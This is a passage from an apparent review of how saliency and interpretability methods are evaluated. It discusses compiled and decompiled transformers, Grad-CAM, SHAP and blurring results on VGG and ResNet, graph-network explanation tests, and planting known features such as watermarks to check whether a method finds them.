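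The evidence on compiled transformers is also mixed. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) objects that RASP makes unrealistic assumptions, such as attention that selects positions outright instead of weighting them smoothly. Tracr avoids some of these problems, but only for a subset of programs and with a limit on text length. But in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) often recovered simple programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. Their method worked on networks that could handle longer inputs than those in training, so the result may not extend to language models, which learn much messier tasks.

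Constructed networks can be made more realistic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) converts compiled transformers into ones whose parameters are distributed like those of trained networks. Rao and colleagues kept the trained ImageNet parameters and changed only the connections, so Grad-CAM's error in their test can't be due to artificial parameters.

A method's successes are less likely to carry over to other models than its failures. Rao and colleagues found that blurring gradient-times-input maps made them much better at picking out the right photograph on VGG11. Blurring didn't help consistently on ResNet-18, or on VGG11 with batch normalization, a common step that rescales the signals between layers. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* found that methods for graphs failed when the correct explanation was large, so success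 with a small planted feature may not extend to models that use many features at once.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that explanation quality differed between families of language models. But the explanations were scored against answers from automatic grammatical analysis, so some models may have scored badly because they relied on words other than those the analysis identified, even if their saliency maps were faithful.

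Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test a saliency method before using it on their own model. The developer first trains models that are certain to use a known feature, then checks whether the method finds it. If these models have the same architecture as the developer's model and similar data, the result is much more relevant than one from a network whose weights were set by hand. But a planted watermark may be easier to find than the fault the developer is worried about. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, SHAP put more of its score on watermarks with larger text, but people most need saliency maps for features they would otherwise overlook.
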